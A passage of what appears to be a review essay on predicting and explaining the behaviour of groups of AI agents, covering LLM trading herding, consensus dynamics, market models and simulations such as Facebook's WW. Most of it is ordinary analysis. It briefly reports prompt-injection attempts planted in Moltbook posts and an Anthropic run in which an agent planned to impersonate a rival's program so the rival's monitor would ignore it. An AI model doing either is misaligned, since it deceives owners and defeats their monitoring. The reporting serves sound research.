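- **Concentration.** One provider has 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. The squares of all the providers' shares add up to 0.66, which is the chance that two random users have the same provider.
- **Agreement between models.** The views of different providers' models have a correlation of 0.48.
- **Personal circumstances.** These account for 40% of the variation in the advice.

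The correlation is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49, so all the clients together are equivalent to about two independent investors. Spreading them evenly over a huge number of providers would raise this only to 3.5. The result depends heavily on the assumed 40% share for personal circumstances. If that share were 80%, the clients would be equivalent to about six independent investors.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By Kohli's formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68.

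Such uniform advice mostly didn't cause crashes in Kohli's simulated stock market. If every agent prefers one company's shares to another's, money moves between the two companies and the market as a whole barely changes. Automatic risk controls were a larger danger. Many agents had a rule to reduce all their shareholdings when prices became volatile or losses passed a threshold. Their sales made prices fall further, which triggered more sales. Spreading clients over more providers changed the severity of these sell-offs by only 0.2%. Varying the risk thresholds, spreading trades over several days and limiting the agents' combined trading reduced their severity by 63%.

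Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The 2008 crash was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents had sold early and started buying again before the bottom. Concentration among providers mattered most when a single provider's models went wrong. False information pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached only the largest provider, which had 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers.

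*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates a market of LLM traders. In the simulation, more capable models behaved more alike, which made prices more accurate when their shared reasoning was right and less accurate when they all read the same misinformation. The simulation used equations for the agents' views instead of running language models, so it cannot show whether real models would turn pessimistic about the whole market at once.

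Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also warned in the speech *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also raised the option of market-wide limits that would slow or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown.

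"Herding" can mean an *information cascade*, in which agents ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them, or it can mean that agents act in unison because they interpret the same news in the same way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of language models' decisions, whereas the figure for finance professionals had been about 20%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the second kind of herding, since agents that never copy each other can still make the same mistake.

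Agents that act alike also complicate the argument that opacity comes from interaction. When they respond to the same news separately, the total is the sum of their responses, and someone who tested one copy of the model could predict it. Interaction begins only when their trades move prices and other agents respond. To predict the whole sequence, a forecaster would need to know how many agents run on each model and which risk rules they follow. Each firm knows this only for its own clients, so no one has all the necessary information, even though the calculation itself might be easy.

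### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its posts are public, which may make it a good place to observe a population of agents with many owners. The best available measurement is a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. In 72 hours, it found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in posts, including 60 duplicate posts from one source.

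These figures describe the content of the posts but don't show whether agents or their owners chose it. An owner can tell an agent exactly what to post or let it choose, and readers may not see the difference. The owner's instructions would settle the question, but the site's public record does not include them. The 60 duplicates look more like one person's campaign than 60 separate decisions by agents. Another investigation found that people could edit existing posts without proving who they were, so the text of a post may not be what the agent originally wrote.

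Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents on the open internet will encounter hostile instructions, but poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of owners for their agents' logs, or by adding agents of their own with known instructions and comparing how they behave.

### Are agents easier to study than human markets?

Researchers can read AI agents' messages and rerun events, which they can seldom do with human traders. The clearest example is a simulated town where one team had every record.

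*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town modeled on Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. One hundred agents worked, shopped and in some cases ran businesses, and software logged every transaction in 91 runs. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level. The ledger fully accounts for this increase, with 1.50 times as many businesses making sales and each taking in 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be due to chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices, whether tourists were few or many.

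The record shows where the money stopped but doesn't fully explain why. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. They may have seen no reason to use it, or the town's design may have made prices too rigid. Regmi and colleagues have not separated these explanations. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but have not tried this easy test. Changing the language model lowered median wealth by 23%, so the findings may not apply to agents in general.

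After two weeks, the wealth ranking of the town's agents was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

Written reasoning also helps, within limits. In the queue experiment, A sometimes wrote in its logs that it was helping C in order to gain an ally, and sometimes that it was doing so to unsettle its competitors without losing anything itself. The queue records alone would not have shown this difference. But Kohli cites research by Yan and colleagues which found that the reasons LLM trading agents give for their trades are not reliably the real ones.

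Researchers also need to know which agents could see one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's contacts determine what information it gets, and that it matters whether the agent responds to the number of contacts who hold a view or to their share. Ten contacts out of a thousand might sway an agent that responds to the number but not one that responds to the share. Researchers choose the network in a laboratory, but outside it each owner knows only its own agent's contacts.

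Human markets have the advantage of central trading records. The Flash Crash investigators had every account's E-mini trades because all of them took place on one exchange, though they didn't have the rules behind those trades. A company investigating a dispute between agents will probably have its own agent's full reasoning but very little information about the other side.

The records an owner does have may be false. In one of Anthropic's conflict runs, an agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Anthropic could see the trick because it had access to every agent's reasoning. If the trick had worked, the rival's owner would have had only a log showing that everything was running normally.

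## Theories of the whole as a substitute for understanding the parts

Physicists can explain the pressure in a car tire without a record of every molecule, because they have a theory of the gas as a whole. If equally good theories exist for interacting programs, missing records and unreadable components matter much less. The last premise of the argument for opacity is that no such theory is available.

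A liter of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules. The ideal gas law ignores them individually and relates properties of the whole:

PV = nRT.

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. Squeezing the gas into half the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls twice as often.

The law depends on three conditions. First, there must be many parts. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a container, the share in the left half typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points with 100 molecules, but by only about three parts in a trillion with a liter of air. Second, the parts must be similar, so that it makes no difference which molecule hits the wall. Third, they must be nearly independent, so that their individual details average out. A large number is not enough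 by itself, as Kohli's estimate for investors with similar AI advice showed.

A magnet is a better model than a gas for programs that respond to one another, because the atoms in a magnet also influence one another. In the simplest theory of a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. Physicists can use this theory to calculate how strongly the whole magnet is magnetized without following any single atom.

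### A magnet's law for language models

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) tests whether the same theory describes LLM agents. *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as the letters "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others and their current choices, then picks an option. It has no memory and no reward, and its prompt doesn't ask for agreement. The researchers keep swapping the letters at random to cancel any slight preference for one of them.

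For most models, the probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

- **m** is the group's average opinion, which is the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second. It is 1 or −1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the group is evenly split.
- **tanh** is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.
- **β** is the *majority force*. At 0, agents choose by coin toss, and at very high values they always join the majority.

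If all agents choose this way, their choices average P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh(βm). The group therefore settles where m = tanh(βm).

| β | Chance of picking an option that 60% hold | Size of m once settled | Share in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57.9% | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 3 | 76.9% | 0.995 | 99.7% |

A majority grows when β is above 1 but shrinks away when β is below 1, because it then attracts fewer agents than it already has.

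Unanimity requires a higher β. The share of dissenters in a settled group is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) of them. This number falls to one when β is (ln N)/2, or 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Chance soon removes the last dissenters above that threshold, but unanimity practically never happens well below it. With β at 1.5, a group of 1,000 would have about 70 dissenters at any time.

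The researchers tested ten GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each had a critical size above which agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* gives the same limits for the published version.

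The law did not fit every case. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against small majorities, though it could evidently count, since a version of it correctly named the most common letter in 97% of lists of 201 letters. De Marzo states in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that all the models followed the law, but the 2025 version makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The law also failed for Llama 3 70B under two of five prompt wordings, and for all the models when the options were "yes" and "no", because they strongly preferred "yes".

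De Marzo also told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that one measured number, β, is enough to predict how a whole group will behave. This holds only for groups close in size to the one where β was measured, because the theory doesn't explain why β falls.

### Groups with a preference

Real choices are rarely meaningless. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, using 100 pairs of opinions on subjects ranging from energy policy to pizza and pasta. They replaced βm in the formula with β(m + h), where h is the model's bias toward one of the opinions.

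If β is above 1 and the bias is small, a group can settle on either opinion, including the one its members would otherwise reject. The group can stay on the unfavored side if the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3. To test this, the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the unfavored side. The formula correctly separated the pairs of opinions for which the groups stayed there from those for which they returned. More than 60% of the pairs were in the danger zone for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

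The theory also predicted how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, it would take to flip a group. In one experiment, 35 of them moved a group of 50 from supporting gender self-identification to supporting biological sex classification, and the group kept its new position after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

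This is good evidence against the fourth premise. Two numbers that describe how each agent responds to the group predict which states the group can stay in. Testers can measure both by showing a single agent invented lists of other agents' opinions, but they may need to repeat the measurements for each new model and prompt. In three of the newer models, β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so the earlier size limits may not apply to those models.

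It is also unclear what determines β. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that groups agreed much less at high sampling temperatures, which make the models' output more random. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found almost no difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that earlier research lacked a theory connecting this randomness to group behavior.

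Sometimes the agents hardly influence each other. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on a grid where each responded to its neighbors. In all three models tested, agreement came mostly from a bias the agents shared. A theory of such a group is easy to find, but it describes how a single agent behaves.

### A theory that fits each step but not the outcome

The standard theory of group opinion, which predates LLM agents, assumed that people repeatedly move toward the average of their neighbors' views. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this on eight small open models by measuring the probability an agent assigned to a claim before and after it received another agent's estimate.

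Averaging predicted single steps reasonably well, but over several rounds it could get the direction of a group's change wrong. Groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents discussing a false claim came to doubt it, while the averaging theory predicted that their belief would rise toward its original average. In this theory, a discussion cannot change the group's average belief, but in real models that average drifts. A drift of 2 percentage points per round is barely noticeable in one exchange, yet after 30 rounds it would take a group from 30% confidence to 90%.

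Engineers who rely on the theory would also focus on the wrong variable. They would study which agents are connected, since the connections determine how fast a group converges. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the connections moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, whereas changing the model moved it by up to 82. These models are far smaller than the ones companies use for serious work, so the result may not carry over. It does show that a theory of a whole system needs to be tested on the whole system, because its errors on single steps can look harmless.

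### Markets with random traders

A theory of a market can sometimes do without a theory of its traders' strategies. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the students in a classroom trading experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. These "zero-intelligence" traders did surprisingly well. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a seller's cost is $5, and one buyer values the item at $10 and another at $4. If nobody may trade at a loss, only the $10 buyer can make a deal, however randomly they all bid. The rule alone ensures that any sale goes to the buyer who values the item most.

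Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, applied this idea to the London Stock Exchange. They wanted to predict the *spread*, the difference between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which anyone offers to buy. In their model, impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Patient traders post an offer at a random price and wait, and some later cancel. The predicted average spread is approximately

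(μ/α) × [0.28 + 1.86 (σδ/μ)^(3/4)].

- **μ** is the rate at which impatient orders arrive.
- **α** is the rate at which patient orders arrive, per unit of price.
- **δ** is the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders.
- **σ** is the size of an order.

Doubling the patient orders halves the spread. If σδ/μ is 0.2, doubling the impatient orders widens the spread by 46%, because they use up the waiting offers faster.

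Farmer and colleagues derived the formula before looking at the data, which covered 11 stocks over 21 months and about six million orders and cancellations. It explained 96% of the variation in average spreads between the stocks, and a similar formula explained 76% of the variation in how quickly prices wandered. These are impressive results for a model that leaves out strategy, though 11 stocks is a small sample.

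The model takes the flow of orders as given and doesn't explain why it changes. It also assumes that buy and sell orders arrive at equal rates and that traders don't react to the price. All of this mattered in the Flash Crash, when sell orders flooded in and buyers withdrew as prices fell. Someone who knew the formula could have expected spreads to widen once patient orders became scarce, but couldn't have used it to foresee the scarcity.

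*An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) lists further failures. The model predicts how spreads and price movements vary with the order flow but not their absolute size, and it produces too few extreme price changes. Later researchers built what *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) calls "low intelligence" models, which describe the placing and canceling of orders more realistically.

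### Where averages stop working

A market can have thousands of participants and still behave like a small group. Suppose one trader accounts for half of all trading and 1,000 others share the rest equally. If each decides independently whether to buy or sell, their combined trading is about as unpredictable as that of four equal traders. The large trader's decision does not average out, so a forecaster has to understand that trader.

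Small groups cause a similar problem even when their members are equal. Okawa's theory predicts a sharp boundary between agreement and disagreement in a group of 1,000, but only a gradual change in a group of 11, which is larger than most teams of LLM agents.

The theory can also work for mixed populations. Okawa fitted it to groups of three identical agents, each group running on GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek, then used it to predict the behaviour of a group with one agent of each kind. The predictions were close to the results, and the mixed group agreed less strongly than the uniform ones. The method averages the models' response curves and calculates the group's behaviour from that average. In Lee's pricing experiment, by contrast, averaging the final results of single-model markets predicted mixed markets poorly. Response curves are more useful because they include what each model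 does when the others behave differently from it. They may be much harder to measure for pricing agents, which also remember earlier periods.

Rare events are a more basic difficulty. A theory based on averages can describe a market's ordinary days well for years and still give no reason to expect a crash. Such a theory is also hard to test, because a model that fits thousands of normal days can look excellent even if it is wrong about the day of a crash.

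Finally, unlike molecules in a gas, the parts may learn the theory and change their behavior in response. The random-trading model predicts that price movements will tend to reverse much more than real ones do. Any trader who noticed such a pattern could profit by buying after falls and selling after rises, which would make the pattern disappear. This is the Lucas critique applied to trading. An attacker who knows the magnet theory can also use it to calculate how many stubborn agents will flip a group. For some pairs of opinions, De Marzo and Bellina's team needed fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten regular agents.

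### Causal emergence

So far these theories have been useful shortcuts. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, goes further and argues that a description of the whole can contain more causal information than a complete description of the parts. He calls this *causal emergence*. In the opposing view, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) calls the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, summaries are useful only because nobody has the computing power to handle every detail.

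Hoel's original measure is *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the starting state gives about the next one. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example with eight states, which could describe a server. In seven of them the server is running, and at each step it moves to one of these seven at random. In the eighth it has crashed, and it stays crashed. If an experimenter starts the server in each state equally often, all eight states are equally likely at the next step, so the uncertainty about the next state is 3 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty if the server had crashed but leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits if it was running.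 The average uncertainty left is ⅞ × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

A simpler description of the server has only two states, "running" and "crashed". Each state always leads to itself, so the starting state determines the next one, and the effective information is 1 bit. This description scores almost twice as high because it drops distinctions that don't affect what happens next.

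*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that the philosopher Joe Dewhurst considers this a fact about explanations, not evidence of new causal powers. The survey also notes that there is no empirical reason to use all states equally often. In the server example, the simple description's advantage depends on this choice. The experimenter crashes the server in one trial out of eight under the detailed description, but in half of the trials under the simple one. If the experimenter crashes it in half of the trials under both descriptions, and divides the remaining trials equally among the seven running states, the detailed description also scores exactly 1 bit and the simple one loses its advantage.

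*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) answers that other measures of causation also give higher values for some summaries. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, treats the original theory's reliance on effective information as a problem and proposes a revised version. Whichever side is right, the simpler description of the server is clearly a good one, because an operator who wants to know whether the website will be up in an hour doesn't need to know which of the seven running states the server is in.

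Causal emergence can't replace an understanding of the parts, because calculating effective information requires the probability of every transition between detailed states. Nobody has those probabilities for a group of LLM agents with different owners. Someone also has to find the right way to group the states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires a usable summary to reproduce the system's behavior at the summary's own level, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld did for cellular automata.

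### What such theories can and can't provide

The fourth premise is false for large groups of similar agents making simple choices, and for some average properties of markets. In these cases, theories of the whole predict the kind of outcome, such as whether a group can agree or how wide a stock's spread will be. They don't predict the day a market will crash, or which letter an evenly divided group will choose, since that choice depends on chance.

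Theories of the whole also explain some outcomes well. Two groups of 50 agents may differ simply because one model's majority force is above 1.96 and the other's is below. This is a better explanation than a transcript of several hundred choices, although it doesn't explain why the models respond differently.

Theories of the whole may be most useful for control. A developer could mix different models to prevent a group of agents from settling on a bad option. Farmer and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce spreads and volatility by rewarding patient orders. Neither measure requires knowing what a particular agent or trader will do next.

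These theories help little with attribution because their equations don't represent individual agents. Suppose 30 stubborn agents are enough to flip a group, and 35 different owners each contribute one. The theory shows that the 35 agents together caused the change. But the group would still have flipped if any one of them had been missing, so each owner could truthfully tell a court that its agent made no difference.

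## Simulation and digital twins

If people can find out what a system will do only by running it, they can run a copy first, as often as they like. A court with a copy of a whole group of agents, for example, could test an owner's claim about their agent by removing it and running the group again. The results depend on whether the copy contains invented rules, a company's real code, or language models standing in for people.

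### An agent-based model, step by step

An *agent-based model* is a simulation that gives each component a rule and computes what the population does. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often automatic selling could turn into a crash. The following model of 100 trading programs adapts one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter used for riots:

1. **Rules.** Each program gets a threshold, a random whole number from 0 to 99, and sells once at least that many others have sold. A program with a threshold of 0 sells immediately.
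2. **Interaction.** Every program sees the running total of sales. The computer keeps checking all the programs until no more of them sell.
3. **Repeated runs.** The researcher draws new thresholds and starts again, thousands of times.
4. **Distribution.** The result is a list of how often each outcome occurred.

Over many runs, fewer than ten programs sell in 76% of runs, at least 50 sell in 9%, and all 100 sell in 2.7%. A single run would show almost nothing about this pattern, and a researcher who stopped after 20 runs would probably not see all 100 sell. This model is simple enough that a formula gives the same percentages. If each program watched only some of the others, or also reacted to prices, the researcher would probably need simulation.

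A *digital twin* is a simulation that is kept matched to a particular real system using data from that system. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* describes the software version as a model that runs alongside its system, drawing on the system's behavior and contributing to it. A twin of the 100 programs would load their actual thresholds every morning and could then forecast what would happen that day, whereas the model above gives only the frequency of crashes. According to the think tank Antikythera, NASA coined the term in 2010 and later applied it to its early spacecraft simulators. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, engineers in Houston used fifteen simulators to work out how to bring the crew home.

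### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of agent-based models, uses the slogan "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) calls this a particularly strong claim because it ranks explanations that grow a pattern from its parts above all other kinds in social science.

The claim is partly right about explanations that only identify an equilibrium. These can show that two booksellers' prices would stay at $40 once they got there, but not that the sellers' programs would ever get there. But the claim is too strong as a general requirement. The majority force explains why one group of LLM agents can reach unanimity and another can't, without anyone having to simulate either group.

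Growing a pattern is also not enough to explain it, because different rules can grow the same pattern. Suppose the 100 programs ignore each other but all read the same news service, which falsely reports a disaster on 2.7% of days. All 100 then sell exactly as often as before. Limiting how many programs may sell in an hour could stop the chain reaction in the original model, but here the remedy is a more accurate news service. More detailed data would distinguish the two models, since the one with the news service never produces a day when only 50 programs sell. Epstein's later *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) starts from the pattern and has a computer evolve rules that generate it. This could turn up rival explanations that a researcher had not thought of, but choosing between them would still require more data.

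Agent-based models have a long record in economics. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) lists among their main achievements a better understanding of systemic risk, housing markets and clustered volatility, the tendency of turbulent days in a market to follow one another. Explanations of typical patterns like these are easier to get right than forecasts. The random-trading model of the London Stock Exchange, which Farmer helped to build, passed a test of average spreads against real records, but this is little evidence of whether such a model could forecast a particular crash.

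### Facebook's simulated users

Facebook's WW simulates a social network on the real platform, whereas most such simulations use a simplified model. In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW as a scaled-down Facebook for bots, built on hundreds of millions of lines of the company's own code. The bots skip the screens that people see, but a friend request from one bot to another goes through the same internal systems as a real one.

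The engineers designed WW to look for three kinds of problem:

- **Rule-breaking.** One bot learns by trial and error to find targets for a scam, while simpler bots play the targets. The engineers search for changes to the platform that make the scammer fail. Hiding likely victims might work, for example, even if nobody can detect the scammers.
- **Privacy faults.** Bots try to see each other's private photos. If one suddenly succeeds after a code change, the change has probably broken a privacy rule.
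- **Social bugs.** These are faults that appear only when users interact, so a test with one user would miss them. Ahlgren and colleagues estimated that they made up as much as 25% of the most damaging faults on the live platform.

WW's bots ran on the same infrastructure as real users but had to stay away from them. Facebook's privacy controls and an extra layer of software limited what each bot could see and do. Read-only bots might look at real data, but the engineers generated artificial social networks for many of the bots that could act. They also kept the bots' activity out of the company's statistics and guarded against bots crashing the live platform. The extra layer also let engineers try out a new restriction on the bots without rewriting Facebook's code.

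Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish *platform realism*, which WW has because it uses the real code, from *end user realism*, which depends on how closely the bots resemble people. Some tests need little end user realism. Bots that just kept sending each other messages were enough to reveal some social bugs in Messenger. But forecasting how people will respond to a change requires realistic bots, and the engineers listed it as an open problem. WW could have shown which posts would rise under Facebook's 2018 weights, but it would have shown Polish parties turning negative only if somebody had thought to include bots that write political posts and seek attention.

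In July 2020, Facebook (2020) still described the project as "in a research-only stage". The company's later reports describe practical uses:

- Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing*, dealt with faults in WW itself. Nobody knows the correct output of such a simulation, so they tested relations between runs. Renaming all the bots, for instance, should not change how many messages they send. About half of the online tests gave inconsistent results, but an offline mode reduced this to zero.
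- Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, turned real reports of harmful posts into tests. One bot posts, another reports the post, a third plays the human reviewer, and the test checks that the platform responds as it did in the original case. Three million records yielded 39 reliable tests.
- Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, describe a permanent population of about 82,000 test users. They post and send messages every day, and over 21,000 employees have used them. In a related experiment on ten successive versions of five apps, test accounts with a history of such interactions exposed 560 crashes. Empty accounts exposed 260, and the accounts with a history found all of those too.

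The last result is good evidence that some faults depend on what users have already done together. All three reports concern software faults, though, not forecasts of people's behavior. A talk at the DeepTest (2021) workshop described WW as a digital twin of Facebook's full infrastructure. That is fair for the code, which stays current automatically, but the bots don't replicate the people who use Facebook.

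### Language models in place of people

LLMs can quickly fill a simulated platform with more realistic users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, created 500 agents from the profiles of people in a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Its feed had five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

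On average over five runs, about 92% of follows stayed within the same political group, and 10% of posts got 90% of all reposts. Strongly partisan agents also had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes:

| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | The most popular agent had 56 followers instead of 203 | Partisan agents gained a bigger advantage |
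| Rank popular posts lower | The most popular agent had 132 followers | |
| Show more posts from the other party | Almost nothing | |
| Favor posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | Partisan agents lost much of their advantage, and slightly more follows crossed party lines | Attention was slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Almost nothing | |
| Hide biographies | Almost nothing | Attention was slightly more concentrated |

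This experiment changed everyone's feed at once, which the field experiments on Facebook and X could not do. Half of each agent's feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a recommendation algorithm, so Larooij and Törnberg go too far when they conclude that the problems arise even without one. When they replaced it with the newest posts, the concentration of followers fell sharply, so the algorithm was causing much of it. Their conclusion is better supported for political separation, which stayed about the same.

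Five runs per setting are also very few. Favoring empathetic posts cut the share of follows within the same group to about 87% on average, but one of the five runs with no changes had the same figure. The agents also had no stated goal of winning reposts, so the simulation probably misses the kind of response that caused trouble at Facebook in 2018.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

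Many such simulations are never seriously tested. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 of them and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers asked a language model to make that judgment. Even the objective checks often tested the wrong thing. A simulation that tests a ranking algorithm needs agents that react to posts as people do, but researchers often checked instead whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Most of the studies also relied on a single run of the simulation. The review later appeared in a journal as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

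A better check is to compare a simulated change with the same change in real life. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 posts from X and replaced two or four posts in some feeds with verified news. They compared the results with an experiment by Yu and colleagues that added news to people's YouTube recommendations. For each extra percentage point of news shown, the news share of the agents' activity rose by 1.33 points when two posts were replaced and 1.11 points when four were, while the news share of people's viewing in the YouTube experiment rose by 1.36 points.

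The match is a weak test because agents that picked posts at random would also have come fairly close, with a score of exactly 1. The most striking result has no human comparison. When the two news posts were at or near the top of the feed, news made up 41% of the agents' activity, compared with 8% when the posts were in random positions. In unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' activity went to the first three posts. Li and colleagues warn that this preference for early posts may come from how language models process long inputs.

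Details that would hardly matter to a person can also change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave GPT-5.2 the same personality description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The format changed how often it cooperated by up to 76 percentage points, but changed another model's cooperation rate by only 1 point. Researchers who tried only one format could easily mistake its effect for a finding about cooperation. Ye and colleagues reasonably want the strongest checks for simulations used to recommend policies.

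*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) builds agents from records of user behavior and questions them to predict which version of a product people will prefer. This could help a company decide which versions to test on real users. But the method predicts individual preferences, so even perfect predictions would not show how users affect each other after a full release.

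### Three obstacles to a useful copy

Facebook could build WW because it owns the code. The Flash Crash investigators had records of the trades but not the programs. Similarly, a company whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent can copy only its own agent. It can often rent the language model that the other agent runs on, but it can't get that agent's instructions or memory. One solution would be a shared test site where companies submit sealed programs that others can run but not read. A regulator could then run two pricing programs together and discover that they produce high prices, without seeing either one's code. The site would have to check that companies submitted the programs they use in practice.

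A copy can also go out of date when the original keeps learning. Copying the learning rule helps only if the copy then gets the same data as the original, and a digital twin can't get future data. In a chaotic system, even small errors in the copy's starting state limit how far ahead it can forecast. It also isn't always possible to run the copy faster than the original. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that WW can't run faster than the real infrastructure, and that speeding up the bots could cause race conditions that would look like faults in the platform.

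Finally, a perfect copy of a system that nobody understands is just as hard to understand. In the simulated town, the researchers had every transaction and still didn't know why owners didn't change their prices. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg argue that LLMs make this problem worse, because a classic agent-based model explains something only if its rules are simple enough to follow. A copy does let researchers change one thing and run it again, which is quick with simple rules but slow with language models. The simulated social network took several hours per run. At three hours each, testing all 65,536 combinations of 16 agents would take one machine about 22 years.

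### What each kind of copy provides

| | Prediction | Explanation | Attribution | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent-based model | The range of outcomes, if someone has measured the rules | Good for showing that a mechanism could produce a pattern | Only inside the model | Good for comparing general rules, such as trading limits |
| Bots on real code, such as WW | Good for software faults, poor for people's choices | Good for faults that engineers can reproduce | Good for tracing a fault to a code change | Good for testing a fix before release |
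| LLM agents as people | At best, the direction of an effect | Weak, because the agents' choices are hard to explain | Weak | Useful for choosing what to test on people |
| Complete digital twin | Good over short periods | Good if the rules are simple | Good for measuring each component's effect | Good for testing emergency measures |

None of the systems described here has a complete digital twin, so the last row shows what one could do in principle. A twin would help most with attribution. Suppose that on the day of a crash, the 100 trading programs each had a different threshold, from 0 to 99, and all 100 sold, each setting off the next. Investigators with a twin could rerun the day repeatedly, removing a different program each time. No programs would sell without the one whose threshold is 0, only 50 would sell without the one at 50, and the other 99 would still sell without the one at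 99.

Investigators would then know exactly how much difference each program made, which they could not learn from any trading record. But these differences add up to 5,050 sales, and only 100 took place, so somebody would still have to decide how to divide the blame.
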